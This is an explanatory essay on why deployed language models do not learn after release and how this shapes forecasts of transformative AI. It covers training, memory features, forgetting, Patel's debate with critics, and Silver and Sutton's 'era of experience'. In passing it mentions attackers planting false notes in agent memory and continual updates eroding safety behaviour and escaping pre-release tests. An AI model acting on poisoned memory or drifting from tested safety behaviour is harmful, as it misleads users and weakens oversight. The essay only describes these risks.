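# Continual learning as a claimed bottleneck on transformative AI

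## Why deployed models do not learn, and why it became an argument about timelines

Continual learning is the ability to get better over time from one's own experience without losing earlier abilities. People do this in any job they hold for more than a few weeks, but large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly do not. Their developers finish training them before releasing them, and conversations with users do not change the model. Some researchers and commentators think this is the main thing that keeps AI from replacing workers, so they expect large economic change to come later. Others think that written notes, longer inputs and broader training will be enough, or that AI will soon be good enough at AI research to solve the problem itself.

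A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the incomplete sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's guesses are close to random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make plausible words such as "right" or "around" more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences. The adjusted weights hold what the model has learned. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use.

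### From pretraining to release

Companies publish little about how they train their leading models, so an open model is easier to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models built by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the data and intermediate weights from every stage of training. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, but its training broadly followed the usual sequence of pretraining and then further training. OpenAI describes the same division for GPT-4, which went through months of pretraining and then a second phase to make it safer and more usable.

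Pretraining came first and took longest. The model was trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 5.5 trillion tokens of text, running on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) for nine and a half days and on 1,024 for another 35. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one on another 100 billion to extend the input it could handle to about 65,000 tokens.

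Post-training then took about nine days. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on prompts paired with good responses. In preference optimisation, it trained on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and its weights changed to favour the better one. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. An older form scores each attempt with a second model trained to predict human ratings. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing that second model with a fixed, rule-based checker. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

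*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy that went into Olmo 3 and separated RLVR into two workloads: a generator that writes the attempts and a trainer that computes the changes to the weights. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, the generator used 87% of the post-training energy, while the trainer's processors sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts. The paper describes the generator as functionally identical to a model serving customers. At release, then, the developer keeps the generator and switches off the trainer, so the model still produces good and bad attempts but nothing uses them to update its weights.

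The full run took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at market prices. The team later continued the reinforcement learning and released the better model as Olmo 3.1. Copies of Olmo 3 that people had already downloaded did not improve. Commercial models also advance through successive versions.

### What happens to a correction

Suppose an accountant asks ChatGPT to summarize her firm's first quarter, and the draft covers January to March. She replies that the firm's financial year starts in April. The next draft is right, and so is everything else in that conversation that depends on the date. The programmer Simon Willison explains on his blog that the software sends the model the earlier conversation again with every new prompt, so her correction is now part of the input. A new chat starts without it, which is why Willison tells people not to spend weeks pasting facts into a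 chatbot in the hope of training it.

Since then providers have added memory features. ChatGPT may, for example, save "financial year starts in April" as a note. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these notes are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete the note. The system looks for relevant notes when they seem likely to improve an answer. The note gives ChatGPT a record to look up but leaves its weights unchanged, though the accountant may well feel that it has learned something about her firm. Telling a model in a chat that it did well does not change its weights either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

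OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, so the correction could eventually end up in a later model's training data, among a vast number of others. But OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts by default, which normally rules this out where knowledge of a particular firm is most useful. Training on the correction would be a poor solution anyway, because a model that serves everyone should not treat one firm's April start to the financial year as a general rule.

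### In-context learning, external memory, fine-tuning and forgetting

The accountant's first chat was an example of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its current input without any change to its weights. If someone shows a model three customer complaints labelled "red", "amber" and "green" under a company's private scheme, it will usually label a fourth in the same way, though the scheme appeared nowhere in its training. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020. The context window, which is the amount of text or other input a model can take into account at once, limits how much material the model can adapt to. Context windows have grown a great deal, and that of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro holds about two million tokens, or some 25 novels, according to Transformer. But the adaptation lasts only as long as the material stays in the window.

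External memory extends the accountant's saved note to files or databases that a model writes and later reads back into its context. In *Learning on the Job*, The Memory Company (2026) attached such a store to two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. After each piece of work, the system turned the outcome or a correction into a plain-language rule, which it retrieved when a similar request came up. Success rates started level with and without the store, then rose for the models that had it and stayed flat for those that didn't. The Memory Company has an obvious interest in the result, but the design is sound enough to show that performance can improve while the weights stay frozen. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with stored notes: old notes can override fresh evidence, summaries can drop a date or identifier that a later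 step needs, and an attacker can plant false notes in one session that take effect long afterwards.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, does change the model's weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on twenty facts, one after another, and tested whether they could both repeat and use each fact. Varied examples of a fact helped the models answer new questions about it more than repeating the same wording did, so even a one-sentence fact takes some teaching. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It suits modest adjustments better than large new skills.

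Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem formally. Tasks arrive in sequence, and each task *i* has a loss *L*ᵢ, a measure of the model's errors on it. At step *k* the learner should keep the sum *L*₁ + … + *L*ₖ low, but it has the data for task *k* and little or none from earlier tasks, so ordinary training reduces only *L*ₖ. Because the same weights serve many tasks, a change that helps the new task can damage performance on the others, and *L*ₖ does not measure that damage. In the Qwen3 experiment, learning later facts could stop a model from answering correctly about an earlier one. In some cases the model still gave the earlier fact a raised probability even though its answers no longer showed it. Hou and colleagues cite similar findings elsewhere,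 in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable.

### Why providers freeze the weights

Forgetting is the first reason, though it is easy to overstate, because developers who still have the old data can limit forgetting by mixing some of that data with the new. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues on models of 405 million and 10 billion weights, including a small share of the original text and using a suitable schedule for the size of the updates kept forgetting close to negligible. Developers therefore do not need to retrain a model from scratch each time they update it. They do need to check that it can still do everything else, which would be a lot of work if the model were updated after every conversation.

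Cost is another reason deployed models do not learn, and most of it lies outside the final training run. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours behind the Olmo 3 family went on experiments, comparisons and failed runs, and that the share was above 91% for each post-training stage. Engineers try many settings and keep the run that worked. A model that updated itself from use would have to do without that search or repeat it constantly. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says most LLM agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) run on fixed weights because continual updates are costly and complex. Separate weights for every customer would add storage and serving costs, although LoRA makes those far smaller.

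Harmful updates are another risk. If a model changed with every piece of feedback, Transformer notes, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would gradually undo its original training. Experiments support the second concern. On TRACE, a benchmark cited by Hou and colleagues, training models on a sequence of new tasks weakened their safety behaviour and their general ability. Freezing also means the released model stays the same as the one tested for safety. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

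Researchers are trying to get past these limits. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that edited some of its own weights and raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. No one had independently replicated the result when the article appeared. Continual learning would also require gains to accumulate across sessions, but each session started again from the original weights.

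### From a missing ability to a disagreement about dates

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition doesn't specify how a system brings about that change, so a frozen model could qualify if it could do enough of the economy's work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to what a system can do, and people disagree widely about what it requires. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI presented AGI as imminent or already here when it released its Astra model in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already said in 2023 that AGI existed, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, holds that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than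 a person and would learn much better. Frozen weights are no obstacle to AGI by the 2023 standard, but today's models are a long way from meeting Bach's.

For economic forecasts, the more useful distinction is between completing a task and replacing a worker. A task comes with instructions, materials and some way to tell whether the result is right, so a model that remembers nothing from earlier work can do it. A job is a long run of tasks in which the later ones depend on what the worker learned from the earlier ones. Suppose a frozen model classifies 85 invoices in 100 correctly on its first day and a new clerk manages 70. After six months the clerk knows the suppliers' habits and the manager's preferences and gets 98 right. The model, if nobody has given it notes, still gets 85 and makes the same kinds of error as in the first week. A test on day one would favour the model, but an employer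 choosing in month six may well keep the clerk, unless the model is so cheap that paying someone to fix its mistakes still saves money. Good notes would narrow the gap, and much of the dispute is about how far.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive depend on views about continual learning. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) published his essay on the subject that June, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that continual learning was their only serious disagreement. Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, while his critic gave the same odds by the end of 2028.

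Patel argues that without on-the-job learning, models will do many parts of white-collar work but will not serve as employees. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants a larger change, in which agents learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the company he co-founded to build such agents. Others, including Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, think existing methods will be enough. Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The reply from *AI 2027* offers a fourth view, that AI will automate its own research first and that continual learning, which might otherwise have taken until 2032, will then follow within the year.

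## The case that AI cannot replace workers until it learns on the job

Patel came to his view by trying to use language models for his own work. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. He wanted models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick clips to post on social media and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which should suit a language model because they are short, self-contained and have text as both input and output. He kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

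He allowed that a model might start out better than the average person at many tasks. His complaint was that it stayed where it started. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Users cannot teach a model this way. They can keep rewriting its instructions, but they cannot give it general feedback and expect better work next month.
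3. Prompts and summaries do not carry tacit skill, the know-how that people pick up through practice and struggle to put into words.
4. Models will therefore do many of the subtasks in a job without being able to fill the job.

Patel illustrates the third premise with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong, and the next student, who had never held a saxophone, had to play Charlie Parker from the notes. Patel thinks this would fail however much the teacher refined the notes. In the analogy, each new session with a model is a new student, and the prompt is the teacher's notes.

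Patel had seen models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions, and its next suggestions were good. When the session ended, the model lost this grasp of his style. Summaries preserved only some of what a model had learned in a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can compact a long session into a short summary to free up space. After Patel did this, the agent would often undo an optimisation that had taken hard work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work less well outside software, where less of the work exists as text.

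### Three bets

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped completely in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He was answering Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had said on the podcast that companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years, even if progress stalled.

He would bet on the other two at even odds. One was that by 2028, AI would do his small business's taxes end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. The other was that by 2032, AI would learn any white-collar job by doing it, as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

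Only the 2032 bet tests the argument about learning. The 25% figure depends on a halt in progress that did not happen. The date for taxes rests mostly on Patel's doubts about computer use, where a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and developers have little training data. The 2032 bet is also hard for Patel to win, because an AI that learned more slowly than people, or only in some occupations, would lose it for him but could still fill many jobs.

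### Whether notes and fine-tuning can do the work of practice

The saxophone example favors Patel's argument because playing one is a physical skill that few people would expect to learn by reading. Much of what an office worker learns is easier to write down, such as which supplier bills late or how the manager likes tables formatted.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Patel's essay point by point and thought that much of the problem came down to effort. A model can take in hundreds of thousands of words of notes, search far more, and write its own software tools, and a user can rerun it from the same starting state as many times as they like. Mowshowitz replied to Patel's essay-writing example that if a few corrected paragraphs were enough to make the model useful, Patel could save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. For the lost optimisation,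 he suggested a comment in the code explaining what the optimisation does and why it should stay, as programmers already write for each other. He admitted that he did not know whether this worked yet.

These replies are strong where the lesson is a preference that examples can show. The Memory Company's results also support them, since its frozen models improved as stored rules accumulated. But someone, or some program, has to recognise a lesson before writing it down. Claude Code's summary failed because it left out a reason that later mattered. As Patel describes them, his human editors noticed many small things for themselves and thought hard about what worked with the audience, without having to be told which things to record.

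In a comment on Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged the claim that users cannot teach a model. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that mass automation of white-collar work would need further AI progress, and he shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for very large changes. But he thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjusting. He thought reinforcement learning could do much the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve the problem for the podcast tasks. An AI could probably run the training itself, he thought, but no company had turned this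 into an easy product.

Some companies are now trying to build models that learn on the job. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe training a separate model for each team, mostly with LoRA and similar kinds of fine-tuning. They were talking to an investor and are not neutral about how well their product works. But if customers can buy a model whose weights change with their team's work, the claim that users cannot teach a model needs qualifying.

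Patel's better defence is that training a model separately for each small task may not be worthwhile. In a December 2025 essay, reposted in Grilo (2026), *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel did not dispute that, but he doubted it would be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. A human assistant learns both without one. Patel makes the same objection to training models in advance on the skills of every occupation.

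The disagreement with Greenblatt is partly about who sets up the training. Patel is probably right that most small tasks will never justify a training run if an engineer has to build each one. But if the model can collect the examples, run the training and check the result, the cost could fall far enough to justify a run for the biologist's slides.

Mowshowitz added that employers already spend enormous amounts on training people, some of whom take years to become worth what they cost. Few firms have made a comparable investment in a model, which he thought sensible while a better one might arrive within months. If progress stopped, the investment would hold its value and more firms would make it. This is a good objection to the 25% figure in particular, though it does not show that the firms' investments would succeed. Patel's estimate assumes that progress stops, and firms would then have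 the most reason to build notes, tools and custom models around the AI they had.

### Whether something else is holding models back

Greenblatt also objected that for most useful tasks, models had more basic weaknesses than an inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025 they could not match human software engineers who had three hours for a task, which he attributed to the models being poor at acting independently or simply confused. He guessed that developers had not tried harder to make deployed models learn because other improvements were easier.

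Experience in software development has since given his view considerable support. In February 2026 Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, and that unfamiliarity with a codebase was not among the main complaints about Claude Code. He has a commercial interest in the product, but coding agents had clearly improved a great deal without learning from the people who used them.

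Patel replied that software is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory. A model can learn much of what earlier workers knew by reading it, which is possible in few other jobs. Amodei thought this supported his own view. If a new engineer needs six months to understand a codebase and a model can get the same understanding by reading it, then reading has replaced learning on the job. Both points have merit. Programmers write down much of what they know because the software will not run otherwise, while a video editor can do excellent work for years and leave almost no record of how she makes her choices.

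Patel's own scores rose too, from five out of ten for his podcast tasks the previous June to perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips in the February interview. All of the improvement came from newer models, and none from working with him. If each release starts from a higher level, a model that never learned on the job could eventually outperform a person with years of practice. Patel answered that he still couldn't raise the model from seven to eight himself, and that this would stop him from handing over the whole job even if computer use were solved.

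By September 2026, Patel's team had handed another part of the editing work to AI. A sponsor's message in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes an agent called Grok Bot. Whenever his editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. An advertisement is weak evidence of how well the agent works, but it describes the division of labour Patel predicted, in which the model does a subtask and the human editor still has the job.

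### Slow adoption or missing ability

People who rate current models more highly often explain their limited use by slow diffusion, the time a new technology takes to spread through the economy. In the December essay Patel called this "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack. He quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI will be able to do whatever lets skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Patel thought AI workers should be even easier to take on, because they could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what they learned with their copies. An employer could also copy a proven model, which avoids the risk of a bad hire.

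Byrnes was writing about a much more capable system than any now on sale. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* defines AGI as something that can autonomously found and run companies, do research and learn new skills, and acknowledges that it does not exist yet. The comparison with immigrants is a good reason to expect such a system to spread quickly, but a poor guide to how fast firms will adopt a tool that can do half of someone's job, since they have to reorganise the other half.

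Amodei told Patel that diffusion was "very real" and gave Claude Code as an example. Any developer can set it up easily, yet large enterprises adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers and security teams have to approve it, and managers have to justify the spending and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both kinds of firm can buy the same product, so a difference in the model's ability cannot explain the delay. But Amodei also said that he did not believe current models were basically AGI, so he was not claiming that diffusion explained the whole lag.

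Revenue offers some support to both sides. Amodei says Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, notes that revenue predictions for both Anthropic and OpenAI had consistently been too low. Patel's critics can fairly argue that customers were buying about ten times as much each year from models that did not learn on the job.

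Patel can point to how low AI revenue still is compared with wages. He put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025. Even $100 billion in revenue would be only 0.2% of those wages. In December he had said that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for models as capable as knowledge workers. The comparison is rough, though, because companies may charge far less for AI than the workers it replaces were paid. A model that does $50 of work for $1 adds only $1 to revenue.

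Fast revenue growth would not by itself prove Patel wrong, either. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would still not have automated all knowledge work. Revenue on that scale fits both his view and his critics', so the number of jobs that firms hand over to AI would be a better test.

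Productivity is closer to what Patel cares about. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and estimated that coding models were speeding up work there by 15–20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. The total had risen fast but was still modest for a company where some engineers had stopped writing code. This fits Patel's distinction between doing tasks and filling jobs, but it does not show that the missing ability is learning, because any slow step that people still do would limit the total in the same way.

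### What laboratories learn from deployment

A year after his first essay, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that laboratories, as well as users, lose out when models cannot learn on the job. He estimated that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to inference (running models for users), and argued that almost none of this work improves the model. Yet only real use reveals what people want from a model, how their organisations work and which mistakes the model tends to make. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

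"Almost none" is too strong for some products. OpenAI, for example, trains on many consumer conversations. In *What I learned this week*, Patel himself explains how a company with a coding product can learn from its users. A programmer may go back and forth with the model ten times before accepting the result. The company can then reward its own model for output like the accepted version and penalise it for output like the rejected drafts.

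The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts which edits a programmer will accept and keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day. Patel treats Tab as an exception that shows the limits of the method, because all the requests train the model in the same narrow skill. He had not seen a model that learned different things for different users. One person's sessions contain too few examples for ordinary weight updates, which he estimates extract about a millionth as much from each example as a human does.

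A model learns much faster from material in its context, but keeping everything there takes a great deal of memory. Patel uses the example of Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion 16-bit weights. Its weights amount to about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. The temporary store that the model builds while reading its context grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Patel therefore thinks a model that learns throughout a career must eventually compress its experience into the weights.

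In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to do that. By June 2026 he thought several methods should work, and singled out on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the model with a whole long session in its context acts as a teacher. The base model attempts similar work without that context, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The base model gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end, and no program has to score the final result. Engram's founders list on-policy distillation among their tools.

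Even with better methods for continual learning, a commercial problem would remain. Patel most wants models to learn how a particular organisation works, and its owners may not want this knowledge in a model that also serves their competitors. Separate weights for each customer would protect that knowledge, but AI labs would lose the pooled learning that makes deployment data so attractive to them.

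In December, Patel expected a laboratory to release something called continual learning during 2026 and human-level learning to take another five to ten years, which is consistent with his 2032 bet. In his sketch of late 2027, an AI works beside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down at the end, which is less detailed feedback than his human editors get on a single rough cut. The base model then absorbs what the AI learned from the successful sessions.

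## The "era of experience": agents that learn from their own streams of interaction

In Patel's sketch of late 2027, a person decides at the end of the week whether the AI's work was good. David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Rich Sutton would rather train an agent on the results of its actions. In their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that AI will soon learn mostly from data that agents generate by interacting with the world. They are more interested in how AI could go beyond human knowledge than in whether it can do an office job, but the agents they describe would also learn on the job.

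### From simulators to human text, and back to trial and error

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning programs mastered backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and other games through enormous amounts of play. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and the same methods never worked on open-ended problems, where many things matter at once and nobody has written down a score. In the era of human data, language models gained great breadth from text, and most researchers dropped learning by trial and error. Silver and Sutton think the field thereby lost the kind of discovery that AlphaZero made when it learned by playing against itself and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. The era of experience is supposed to combine that kind of discovery with the breadth of language models.

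*Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives several reasons why human data will not be enough. Most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model are already used up or soon will be. Text also cannot contain theorems or medicines that nobody has discovered. And when experts rate a model's answers before seeing how they work out, the model gets no credit for a strategy that the experts underestimate. In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, co-author David Silver has since compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut. The point about undiscovered knowledge is the strongest, because it does not depend on how much text is left. However, a model could still combine known results into new ones, so it need not be limited to what people have already written.

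The paper proposes four changes:

| | Models trained on human data | Agents that learn from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Time span | Short conversations, with little carried over | One stream lasting months or years |
| Actions and observations | Text to and from a user | Also software, sensors and instruments |
| Reward | An expert's opinion of the answer | A measured result, such as an exam mark |
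| Reasoning | Imitates human chains of thought | Plans with a learned model of consequences |

### A health agent, step by step

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices. Suppose a user asks it to improve his fitness. The agent observes that he sleeps six hours a night and walks 4,000 steps a day. It uses a world model, a learned predictor of the effects of its actions, to compare possible suggestions, such as a local gym or a health podcast. It suggests an evening walk. Over the next two weeks, his watch records more steps, and the agent receives a reward based on the change. If the reward is higher than expected, the agent becomes more likely to suggest similar things to him. It also corrects the world model wherever his sleep or heart rate differed from the prediction.

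The time span matters because exercise may make a person feel worse before it helps. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a benefit that arrives after 60 days counts for about 0.2% of its full value, so it barely affects the agent's choices. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about 55%.

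Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to calculate the reward, so that the user doesn't have to write it himself. This network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. Suppose it starts by giving half a point for each extra hour of sleep and half a point for each extra thousand steps. Long late walks add 4,000 steps but cut sleep by an hour, so they score 1.5. Shorter, earlier walks add 2,000 steps and half an hour of sleep, so they score 1.25. The agent therefore learns to recommend late walks, and the user complains that he is exhausted. Training the reward network on his complaint raises the value of an hour's sleep to two points. Late walks now score 0 and early ones 2, so the agent learns to recommend early walks instead.

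Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. The outer level adjusts the reward to satisfy the user, and the inner level adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn the reward. A few remarks from the user can therefore direct months of learning from his watch data. They count his complaint as a grounded reward, one that comes from the consequences of an action, because he is reporting what happened to him. Similarly, someone who has eaten a cake can say more about the recipe than an expert who has only read it.

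### What AlphaProof demonstrates

The paper's main recent evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, software that checks each step of a proof.

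Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the checker is fast, very reliable and needs little compute. A health agent with one user observes one night's sleep a day, so it would need about 270,000 years to observe a hundred million nights. A service with a million users could do it in 100 days, but it would mostly learn what helps people in general, and this user wanted an agent that understood him. AlphaProof also didn't have to learn how its environment worked, because the rules of the proof system determine the result of each step. It is good evidence that practice can take a system far beyond its human examples when answers are easy to check, but we can infer little from it about work where results come late and nobody agrees on how to score them.

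### Sutton's case against models that stop learning

Sutton has since made a broader case against models trained on human text. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he says that learning and having a goal are central parts of the mind, and that fluent use of language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Pretraining does not take into account what happens when someone acts on the text. Sutton gives the example of pronunciation, where a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell her which muscles to move to say it. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he also argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries.

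This goes too far as a description of current models. RLVR rewards them for answers that turn out to be correct, and coding agents run their programs and read the error messages. Sutton's criticism is more accurate after release, when the weights stop changing. Javed takes a milder position, accepting any amount of pretraining and saying the big disagreement is only about letting models learn afterwards. A footnote in the 2025 paper is more permissive still. It allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in context, so a frozen model that used a long enough record of its experience could in principle qualify.

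Sutton and Javed base their argument for continued learning on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex AI systems could not fully model each other, let alone everything else. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations, and one that suits the agent's current part of the world will be poor elsewhere. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients but deals with only 80 in any month, and its model has room for accurate details on 100. If the model stores details on a fixed, random 100, it will cover roughly eight of the month's 80 clients. If it can replace old details with new ones, it could cover all 80 with the same capacity.

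By the same reasoning, Sutton calls the laboratories' reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake", because any program that generates a world will generate a small one. Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers had built those simulators and kept fixing them when they did not match real roads. He proposed that the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

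The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that AI needs continual learning to do most jobs. People's knowledge is incomplete too, and an accountant needs to know only a small part of the world. The model in the client example could also look up the 80 clients in a database. But notes help less when a skill itself has to change, as in Patel's saxophone example. Javed mentions people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn to walk by watching their feet.

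### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company. They want to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's outline of the design, every component learns continually and each weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error.

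The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes the lab's first research post, which extends IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992, to neural networks. *Learning to Forget* (2026) restates the original algorithm, which trains a simple predictor whose output is the sum of each input *x*ᵢ times its weight *w*ᵢ. The error δ is the correct value minus the prediction. Each weight changes by αᵢδ*x*ᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(βᵢ) is its step size. The algorithm also adds θδ*x*ᵢ*h*ᵢ to βᵢ, where θ is a small constant and *h*ᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to that weight. The step size therefore grows when a new error pushes the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, and shrinks when the error pushes it back.

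Suppose the health agent predicts sleep from how much coffee the user drank and from that day's lottery numbers. At first, errors keep pushing the coffee weight in the same direction, so the agent learns it quickly. Errors push the lottery weights up one day and down the next, so the step sizes for those weights shrink until the noise hardly moves them. Small steps should also protect old knowledge, which is one half of Sutton's solution to catastrophic forgetting. The other half is continual backprop, which keeps adding units with random weights that the network can use to build new features.

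In Oak Lab's tests the new version, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern where standard training picked up the noise. This result is encouraging for the learning rule, but building a trillion-weight agent is much harder. Javed doubts that anyone could simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the model has to learn its step sizes from the beginning along with everything else. He also expects the first systems to perform worse than current ones, and he concedes that just storing a trillion weights in today's memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton relies on better hardware to reach that figure. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent would have to run on 2,000 watts now to run on 20 watts then. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but Oak Lab has yet to demonstrate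 this.

Silver is working on a much larger budget. After leaving DeepMind, he founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of the six people it added by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. It has chosen Google Cloud's Vera Rubin processors to build what it calls superlearners (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). The money and the hires show that serious people believe in the idea, but they are not research results.

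The two men's public statements have also diverged. In 2025 they wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for the new era, which they called imminent. When Sutton announced Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for fundamentally new ideas. If he is right, their 2025 timeline was probably too optimistic.

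### Learning by watching as well as by doing

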